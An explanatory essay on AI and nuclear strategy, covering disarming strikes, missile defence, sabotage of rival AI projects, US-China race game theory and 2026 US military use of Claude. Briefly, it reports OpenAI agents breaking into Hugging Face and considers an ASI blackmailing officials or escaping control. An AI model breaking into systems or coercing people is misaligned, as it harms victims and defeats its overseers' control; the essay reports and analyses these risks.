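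Moving launchers at random prevents an attacker from predicting where they will be, but a drone overhead can still see them. Much therefore depends on whether an attacker could continuously track every moving target.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot be relied on to make a disarming strike possible. Part of the difficulty, as Lin explains in his review of the book, is that a sensor may be faulty or an enemy may have planted a report, so the attacker needs some theory of which data to ignore. More data will not supply that theory, because the new data may be unreliable too. In a KBIA radio interview (2023), Geist said that buying a bigger computer cannot make up for knowledge you do not have.

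Geist also draws on computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To combine data from many sensors, a computer must decide which reports refer to the same object. If one radar detects 20 vehicles and a second radar detects 20 vehicles a few minutes later, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair the detections. Good methods can find the best pairing without trying every one, but with three or more radars, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Each additional sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but also makes the calculation larger. If the calculation takes too long, the launchers will have moved. According to Fearon, Geist thinks the problem may be intractable even for quantum computers.

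Geist and Alvin Moon applied the same approach to AI more generally in a 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. They look for limits that computational complexity and the laws of physics would place on any computer, and they present the result as a preliminary framework. If finding an exact answer takes more steps than any computer could perform in time, even a superintelligent computer will not find it.

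Lin admires Geist's book but gives two reasons why the task may not be hopeless. Proofs of intractability apply to the worst cases, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer with far less work than an exact one. A nearly complete picture would be extremely useful in a conventional battle but probably not enough for a disarming strike, because an attacker that located 97 of 100 launchers would leave three able to fire. The defender can also push the attacker towards the worst case. Fearon cites Geist's point that decoys and other deceptions can make the problem arbitrarily harder.

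An attacker might not need the calculation, because a spy, a stolen patrol schedule, a tracking device or one of Aschenbrenner's tiny drones could reveal a launcher's position directly. Geist's argument therefore seems strong against the idea that better analysis alone would expose a nuclear force, but weaker against the idea that new ways of collecting information would.

Earlier predictions of total visibility have been wrong. In October 1996, the US Air Force chief of staff said that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That quarter is over, yet both armies in Ukraine have used large numbers of decoys to make each other waste ammunition. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, AI will help those who hide as well as those who search. For example, underwater drones could imitate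 a missile submarine and adjust their signals to keep up the deception.

### Disabling command and control

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons. Besides hacking, Aschenbrenner imagines drones that could threaten all of a rival's leaders with instant death. He also speculates that new science might let a state remotely deactivate all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI could generate deceptions so elaborate that a government would no longer understand what was happening around it. However, they treat a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure as subnuclear dominance, because the country would still have its nuclear deterrent.

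Fearon's main answer is to isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks. States already do this with much of their equipment, and he thinks they should do so more rigorously if the threat grows. OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face over the internet in July 2026, but an isolated launch system has no such connection. Some orders still have to travel by radio. For these, Fearon suggests strong encryption combined with tables of random codes that the sender and receiver hold on paper. If the codes are truly random, kept secret and never reused, even an ASI could not decipher the message, though it might still be able to jam the signal.

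Fearon also argues that the effects of such an attack would be temporary. The defender could repair its communications or switch to another channel, so the attacker would need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before that happened. Software that damaged the weapons themselves might have a longer effect. His example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet also shows a weakness in his main answer, because it got into the plant even though the plant had no internet connection.

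Fearon offers no defence against an ASI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the officers who control its nuclear weapons. He says nuclear deterrence might not even be among a government's five biggest problems in that case.

An attack on the chain of command could also cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower levels if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". North Korea may not have the equipment to do this, but an attacker would have to be very sure of that.

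### Near-perfect missile defence

A state that could shoot down every incoming missile would not have to find enemy launchers or stop enemy commanders from giving orders. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its partners reportedly intercepted 99 percent of the missiles, which he puts at 300. He thinks robot factories could eventually produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues also list an anti-missile system among possible superweapons, one that would remove a rival's ability to strike back.

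The Iranian attack is weak evidence for this. Israel could tolerate the 1 percent that got through because the warheads were conventional. Three nuclear warheads, 1 percent of 300, could destroy three cities.

The United States is already pursuing a national missile shield through Golden Dome, a programme the Trump administration began in 2025. Fearon thinks the obstacles to a perfect shield are even greater than those to a disarming strike. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, surround its warheads with cheap decoys, or send a warhead partly around the earth so that it arrives from an unexpected direction. If it feared an ASI would take over its communications with the missiles, it could program them before launch and then break off contact, although Fearon admits this would be dangerous.

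Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a rival could use undersea drones, or smuggle small devices into the country in advance and hide them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear weapon over very long distances, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon considers the objection that AGI would detect the smuggling too, but seems doubtful.

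These alternatives would be risky for the state that used them. A country that hid nuclear bombs abroad would have to trust the people guarding them, and a war could start if the bombs were discovered. An effective American shield could therefore make nuclear weapons harder to control without making American cities safe.

### The odds of complete success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and that the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is independent of the others. If that chance is 99 percent, the attacker has about a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. If it is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90 percent.

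| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.01 | 99 percent |

An attacker could combine two imperfect methods to get the 90 percent result. If a strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and missile defences stop nine out of ten surviving warheads, each warhead has only a 0.1 percent chance of reaching its target. A missile shield that could never stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Russia and China therefore have reason to worry about Golden Dome even if they think a perfect shield is impossible.

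The result again assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is false if all the launchers share a weakness. Suppose the attack depends on a single secret method that has a 99 percent chance of exposing every launcher and a 1 percent chance of exposing none. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of complete success rises from 37 percent to 99 percent. If the method fails, all 100 launchers can fire back.

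The attacker's weapons could also all fail for the same reason. A mistake in the targeting software could send every weapon to a decoy, and firing more weapons would not correct it. The thousands of interceptors Aschenbrenner describes have the same weakness. If the defender's radar misidentifies a warhead as a decoy, all of the interceptors may fail to target it.

Fearon does not see how an attacker could find out which of these cases it was in. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps and can happen only once. Air traffic control is also very complex, but its operators learn from each day's flights. Nobody can practise against another country's real nuclear forces, so any estimate of success would have to come from simulations. An ASI might build better simulations than people can, but it would be very difficult to tell whether they were accurate.

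His argument applies more strongly to the whole operation than to its parts. A navy could test a new detection method on its own submarines and then use it to follow foreign ones for years in peacetime. But it would not learn how those submarines would behave in a war, when the other side might send more of them to sea and use countermeasures it had kept secret. Lin points out that the defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker and can test countermeasures in simulated attacks. An American president whose ASI estimated a 99 percent chance of success would have to risk American cities without anyone being able to check the estimate.

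### Limits that might not apply to a superintelligence

Fearon could address only the methods of attack that people had thought of by 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientist Daniel Deudney and his co-author Devanshu Singh, who believe that an ASI would have powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people wondering whether an ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla might imagine a stronger animal but not a rifle. Similarly, decoys and isolated networks might not protect against whatever an ASI invented.

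Experts have been wrong about the limits of technology before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine." The next day, after reading his remarks, Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If an ASI can do anything the laws of physics allow, someone can always imagine a threat that defeats every defence. The only rational policy would then be to destroy advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build an ASI first would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such power. Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what an ASI could not do. It could not travel faster than light, predict a coin toss without the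 necessary information, or predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a particular year.

This is a good argument about how to choose policies, but it does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible. Fearon accepts that the limits he proposes are not tight. Some are much firmer than others. For example, an ASI could not deduce a secret random code, but his belief that submarines will remain hard to find is an engineering judgement that could be wrong.

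If an ASI had godlike powers, the danger of losing control of it would also be greater. Rendall and colleagues think the main question is whether humans would remain in control at all.

### Crises and nuclear build-ups

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a complete disarming strike possible. Suppose new sensors reduced the number of Chinese weapons likely to survive an American attack from dozens to a handful. In peacetime, an American president would still have little reason to attack, because even a few nuclear explosions on American cities would outweigh almost any political gain. Fearon considers such a deliberate attack unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis. If war seemed close, China might consider using its weapons before it lost them. The United States, knowing this, might consider striking first.

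Such fears could be dangerous even if they were mistaken. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, emphasises that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A false claim that an ASI had made Russian submarines visible could therefore raise tensions almost as much as a true one. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to be careful about promising AI wonder weapons. It also suggests, more optimistically, that chronic uncertainty about the nuclear balance might make both sides more reluctant to strike first.

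A nuclear build-up seems more likely than a deliberate attack, because states have usually responded to new threats to their forces by building up. When missile defences threatened ballistic missiles, Lin recounts, the nuclear powers put several warheads on each missile and added devices to help them get through. More launchers would also help. In the illustration above, an attacker with a 99.9 percent success rate against each launcher has a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100. If the defender builds 300 more, the chance of destroying them all falls to 67 percent. This would restore some of the defender's deterrent, but both countries would face the risk of accidents with a larger arsenal.

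Leaders who feared losing contact with their forces might also allow junior officers or computers to launch nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* tentatively concludes that states are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are less confident that they could retaliate. The Modern War Institute essay asks whether Golden Dome might lead America's rivals to automate retaliation. If it did, a programme meant to protect Americans from nuclear attack could make an accidental attack more likely. A rival that saw a disarming capability coming might also try to sabotage the American AI project first.

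### British, French and other allied forces

The consequences for Britain and France have to be inferred, because Hendrycks and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, focus on disarming rivals. A method that exposed Russian submarines would probably expose British and French ones too. Britain relies entirely on four submarines for its nuclear deterrent and keeps at least one on patrol. France also has four nuclear-armed submarines, as well as nuclear missiles that its aircraft can launch.

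Small forces are much easier to destroy completely. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each target would have a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of 100 independent launchers. If Britain had only one submarine at sea and the rest were in port, where they are easy to hit, its deterrent would have a 1 percent chance of surviving. An attacker could therefore be able to disarm Britain with capabilities far too limited to disarm Russia.

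Britain and France don't expect the United States to attack them. The danger would come from Russia, which might develop or steal the same method of threatening their submarines. If the United States had the method first, both countries would want to know how it worked so that they could protect their submarines, and the American government could decide how much to tell them. Britain already depends on the United States for its Trident missiles. France might find the new dependence harder to accept, because it built its nuclear force partly to avoid relying on American decisions.

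They could respond by keeping more submarines at sea, buying decoys or adding other kinds of launcher, but these measures would be expensive for countries with much smaller defence budgets than America's. Neither has a lake like Superior or Baikal. Missile defences could also be a problem for them. In the 1970s Britain developed Chevaline, an upgrade with decoys for its Polaris missiles, because it feared that they would not get through the defences around Moscow. Much better Russian defences would revive that problem, especially if only one British submarine could fire.

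An American ability to disarm Russia could in some ways make the European allies safer. The United States has promised to defend NATO members even though Russia could destroy American cities in return, and Europeans have long wondered whether a president would take that risk. The promise would be easier to believe if Russia could not retaliate. But an incomplete strike might be worse for Europe than for the United States, because Russia has many nuclear weapons that can reach Berlin or Warsaw but not Chicago. European governments would want a say in any decision to attack, but the United States would not need their permission.

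An ally without nuclear weapons could also start a crisis. South Korea already plans to use conventional weapons against North Korea's nuclear forces in a war, and the Modern War Institute essay raises the question of what would happen if it acquired much better tracking and targeting systems. South Korea might become more willing to strike early, and North Korea more willing to fire first. American troops are stationed in South Korea, so a decision made in Seoul could draw the United States into a nuclear war.

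## The race scenario: sabotage, preventive attack and mutual restraint

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that this view was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. The dominant view in American politics was still that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

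If Congress funded such a programme and China's leaders came to believe it would succeed, they could speed up their own research, steal the American models, sabotage the project, attack it openly or propose that both sides stop. Germany and Japan had few of these choices in the 1940s, because they knew very little about the atomic project and could not reach it. A modern project would be much harder to hide. Katzke and Futerman point out that a foreign government could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers.

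### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to act before it finishes. If the United States kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate every other country, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They call the resulting deterrence regime, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

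The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out how the project works and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the power plants or cooling systems that the data centres need.
4. Armed forces attack the data centres themselves.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

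Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because the earlier steps should be fairly easy. A leading AI project needs huge buildings full of chips, a lot of electricity and constant cooling. A state could put its data centres deep underground to protect them from missiles, but this would add years of work and enormous costs, and a hacker or a bribed employee could still get in. Since no state could protect a bid for dominance, none would have a good reason to start one. They think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want states to make it more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

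Sabotage also has an advantage over a disarming nuclear strike, because it can be useful without being complete. A nuclear strike that destroyed nine of ten missile launchers would leave one that could still destroy a city. Suppose instead that a training run needs ten equal data centres for 100 days, and an attacker disables nine of them. If the work could continue at the remaining site, it would take about 1,000 days, which might leave the project years behind.

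This advantage shrinks once training ends. The developer can store copies of the finished model in several places, and even one data centre might be able to run it well enough to do harm. A saboteur therefore has to act early, when it is hardest to know whether the project is dangerous.

### Detection, thresholds and attribution

A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's project in time would have to know how close the rival was to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two mistakes the government might make. It might miss an important advance and let its rival become dominant, or it might mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. Trying harder to avoid one mistake makes the other more likely.

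Satellites can see data centres, but according to AI Frontiers, computing power, chips and buildings are probably not enough to forecast what a model will be able to do. Algorithms keep becoming more efficient, so the same building could support a much more capable system a year later. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was winning.

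David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, examines MAIM in *Refining MAIM*. Schemes to stop dangerous AI projects by force assume that AI development passes through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. If that stage lasted only a few weeks, or looked like normal research from outside, a government might not act in time.

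AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, suggests looking for "intelligence recursion", which it calls the most plausible route to dominance. The term means fully autonomous AI research and development, so it excludes today's AI-assisted research.

This line is clear in theory, but a foreign government might not be able to tell when a company had crossed it. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, before judging how much AI was speeding up research there, and an Anthropic co-founder still found the amount hard to determine. Chinese spies would probably know less than METR did, and they would be reporting to leaders deciding whether to attack.

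Even with an accurate warning, governments could disagree about the rules. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, fear confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because governments would be far less clear about the geopolitical rules of engagement. During the Cold War, everyone understood that a nuclear strike on a city was an act of war. Governments have not agreed whether hacking a data center's cooling system is also an act of war, or how large a response it would justify.

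The victim might not know who had attacked it. After Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI took four days to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. A state that sabotaged a training run would take much more care to hide. If the model then performed badly, its developers might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary error, or a Chinese attack from a Russian one. Secrecy protects the saboteur from retaliation but weakens deterrence, because a government that does not know about the sabotage will not learn to fear it.

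Katzke and Futerman accept that if developers learned to train the most capable models across many scattered sites, or needed much less computing power, outsiders would find their projects harder to identify. Supporters of MAIM can answer that chips, electricity and skilled people would remain vulnerable, and that slowing a project might be enough. That answer is reasonable as long as superintelligence requires vast amounts of computing power.

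*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), also evaluates MAIM and its analogy with mutual assured destruction. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state must attack first, because of something its rival might be able to do later. That is closer to preventive war than to nuclear retaliation. Another essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM compelling but starts from a very different assessment of the dangers. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

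States might resort to sabotage even though it is dangerous. Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that MAIM is a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is developing ASI alone, and will therefore attack its data centres or energy supply. Frightened governments might attack even if the critics are right that sabotage would work badly.

### Whether a nuclear power would attack

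States have sometimes used force to stop a rival from acquiring a powerful weapon. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, for example. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964, and decided against it.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why the United States and China might not attack each other's AI projects. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the programme. Above all, both countries have nuclear weapons. Citing Wildeford and Delaney and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly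 going through an intelligence explosion. The United States, after all, accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Katzke and Futerman are more worried. They argue that China might choose a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Chinese strategists base their idea of stability on mutual vulnerability, which an American ASI might remove. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries behind regularly went to war. War games can show what players might try, but the players don't face the consequences of a real war.

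Pruet and colleagues argue that the decision to attack depends on how quickly AI's benefits arrive. In their example, one country leads and the other is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small increase in resources can suddenly produce a decisive advantage, that country may see an attack as less harmful than the future it would prevent. Both sides are therefore safer when there is a belief that there is still time to respond.

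In an invented example, China expects a loss of 100 if the United States gains a decisive advantage. An open attack would itself cause China a loss of 20 and have a 50 percent chance of stopping the American project. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the project would otherwise have more than a 40 percent chance of success. If covert sabotage were equally likely to work but caused China a loss of only 2, it would be better than waiting whenever the project's chance of success was above 4 percent.

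If the benefits are gradual, China would lose only 15 from an American success. An open attack is then never worthwhile, because its benefit to China is at most 7.5, even if American success is certain. Covert sabotage is still worthwhile if the chance of American success is above about 27 percent. Gradual progress may therefore make a war over AI unlikely without ending sabotage, unless the saboteur expects the other side to find out and escalate.

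Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. If the United States made a sudden advance in hacking, China might fear that it would soon be unable to penetrate American data centres or protect its own, although the advance would not give the United States better submarines. China could then have a reason to act early even if ASI was still far away.

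American allies could suffer in such a conflict without having any say in the project that caused it. Katzke and Futerman include semiconductor factories as well as data centres among the likely targets. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Making those chips also requires machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Building American data centres in remote places would not protect Taiwan's factories or ASML.

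The United States might also be the attacker. CNAS advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run six times, on how Washington should respond to a $200 billion Chinese AGI programme. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether developing AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Their views on this influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress.

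### Resilience as an alternative

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI whoever is ahead. A Cold War air force that could ride out an attack did not have to launch its missiles at the first warning, and the strategy would apply the same idea to AI. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow progress down. Mueller had earlier co-written the RAND commentary on MAIM.

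A country might prepare for cyberattacks by keeping copies of important models in several places, giving data centres spare power supplies, and training military units to fight after losing their networks. If it could recover from an attack in days, it would have less reason to panic when its rival announced a breakthrough. Many of these measures do not require a superintelligence, so allies could adopt them too.

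Rideout conflicts with MAIM over whether AI projects should be vulnerable to attack. MAIM depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, so that no country can succeed in a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to withstand attacks. China might find a well-protected American project more threatening, because it could no longer stop the project by sabotage. China would have to rely on other defences, or attack before the protection was in place.

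If AI confers military power slowly, resilience is likely to be the better investment, because armed forces would have time to find out what a new weapon could do and adapt to it. If a superintelligence could overwhelm every defence within weeks, spare generators and backup radios would achieve little. So far, organisations have taken years to absorb new technology, which favours Rideout, but this evidence comes from AI systems much weaker than the ones that might make the strategy fail.

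### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Supporters of a race to ASI usually assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They reason that China would understand the danger and have grounds to attack before the American ASI was ready. Even if the United States avoided a war, it could still lose control of the ASI or face a coup by the people who ran it.

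They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise how important ASI is. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely for a project of such size.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. But that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

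A longer American lead would give China a much stronger reason to use force, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a long lead for a safety pause.

If China could steal the models, the United States might lose its lead, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Security good enough to prevent theft would make sabotage or an attack more attractive to China. Moving the whole project to a few heavily guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

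The argument is strongest against people who expect ASI to make its owner all-powerful. Someone who wants better AI for more modest reasons, such as helping to defend Taiwan, can reject the idea that ASI gives a decisive advantage and still want to stay ahead. China would then have less reason to start a war over the project. Katzke and Futerman can reply that this is competition for a general technological advantage, which they distinguish from a race to ASI. That distinction may be hard to maintain if the same companies, chips and models serve both purposes.

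### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains itself | Mutual restraint: 4 for each | United States 0 (restraint alone), China 3 (racing alone) |
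| The United States races | United States 3 (racing alone), China 0 (restraint alone) | Mutual racing: 1 for each |

Let *p* be the probability that China restrains itself. If the United States restrains itself, its average payoff is 4*p*. If it races, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* is at least 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* is at least one half.

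Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. Governments that trust each other can therefore keep an agreement without outside enforcement, but without that trust they may race even though both would prefer to stop.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing gives the United States an average of 1 + 4*p*, which is larger than the 4*p* from restraint whatever *p* is. The American government would race even if it was certain that China would not. China would reason the same way, and each country would end up with 1 when both could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the other side's intentions cannot solve it. An agreement would also need penalties for cheating large enough to make racing alone worth less than 4.

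Whether the payoff is 3 or 5 depends mostly on what a government expects to happen if it wins. A president who is confident of controlling ASI and using it to dominate China might choose 5. One who expects a war or a loss of control on the way should choose a much lower number. Decision-makers might also value success more than the country does if it would make them personally more powerful.

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification need not be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. Their published payoffs appear to contain an error, since they make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. If the payoffs for the two one-sided outcomes were swapped, the intended numbers are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other side reciprocates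 is above one in nine. This supports their argument only if racing is about as dangerous as those numbers imply.

Other researchers use the less hopeful game, the prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that the United States and China could end up in one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, begins with a version that the two countries play once. Cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will discourage a race.

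Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. All three make competition worse, even repeated play, which in many games helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. A breakthrough that could end the competition might remove that protection, since the loser would have no chance to punish the winner. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he includes growing risks to both countries from misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals. The effect resembles lowering the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. These models show which beliefs lead to a race but cannot test whether those beliefs are true.

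### China's aims

American leaders often say the race has already begun. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But if China is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States could be preparing for a race that its own actions might start.

CNAS considers four interpretations of China's policy and how far each suggests that China is pursuing AGI. It finds that China's approach is best understood as a messy, still-changing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the central goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it might never be. Rendall and colleagues likewise concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

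Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so China could still decide to race later without starting from nothing. An American crash programme might help persuade it to do so. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security. In the trust dilemma, this would lower both sides' estimates of *p*, perhaps to below one half.

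The United States has made a similar mistake before. It started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near success, but the American project continued.

### The case for competing anyway

The US government could believe that China is probably not racing and still be unwilling to risk the country's security on that belief. China's intentions could change faster than the United States could rebuild an abandoned research programme. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose if it races, but that if it holds back, it might discover too late that China did not.

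Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this fear. In their example, the United States is close to ASI and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because it prefers a 10 percent chance of disaster to a 20 percent one.

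In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. More capable AI might, for instance, help governments monitor arms agreements and avoid miscalculations. These benefits depend on the two countries surviving the period when each is unsure what the other has built.

CNAS advises the United States to compete and cooperate at the same time. Washington should keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, it argues, but also track progress towards AGI and discuss AGI with China and American allies. CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. A policy that is safe in the first phase could be very dangerous in the second, when the country behind may think this is its last chance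 to act. CNAS adds that it may be impossible to tell when one phase has ended.

The 10 percent in Katzke and Futerman's example covers only the danger of losing control. Stopping would be the safer choice if going ahead also created a 15 percent risk of a catastrophic war with China, or if an agreement reduced the chance of a secret Chinese ASI from 20 percent to 5 percent.

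## American military AI in 2026: Venezuela, Iran and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American armed forces used Anthropic's Claude in two major operations: the January raid that seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and a campaign against Iran, fought mostly from the air, that lasted from 28 February to 8 April. Claude is a large language model, a type of AI that can summarise reports, answer questions and write software. Just before the first strikes on Iran, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) broke with Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for every purpose the law allows.

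### What Claude did

Little is public about Claude's part in the Venezuelan raid. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude and that this deepened its tension with Anthropic. An unnamed official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Anthropic had raised Claude's use in a way that implied disapproval, because people were shot during the raid. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. These accounts do not show whether Claude summarised a few reports or helped to plan the assault.

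Accounts of AI use in the attack on Iran are more detailed. Mint's *US defence contractors are removing Anthropic's AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude before the attack to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. It did so through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources in a single display. Paul Scharre (2026), a military analyst at CNAS, writes that American aircraft were often redirected to new targets mid-flight, and that the military used AI to rank targets and assemble strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons sent on a mission. He thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield.

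It is much harder to establish what difference the AI made. Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* cites people familiar with the matter who said Claude was working well and had become central to operations against Iran. They may be right, but they were anonymous, and nobody has published a comparison of strikes planned with and without AI. A useful comparison would cover how long planners took to choose a target, how often they chose the wrong one, and whether the strike achieved anything.

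The United States carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, or about 330 a day, but that pace alone does not show that AI made a difference. In the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks without language models. Many of those sorties were not attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the Gulf War shows that an air force with enough aircraft, bombs and trained staff can fight at a very high tempo without AI.

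### American strikes and Iranian missiles

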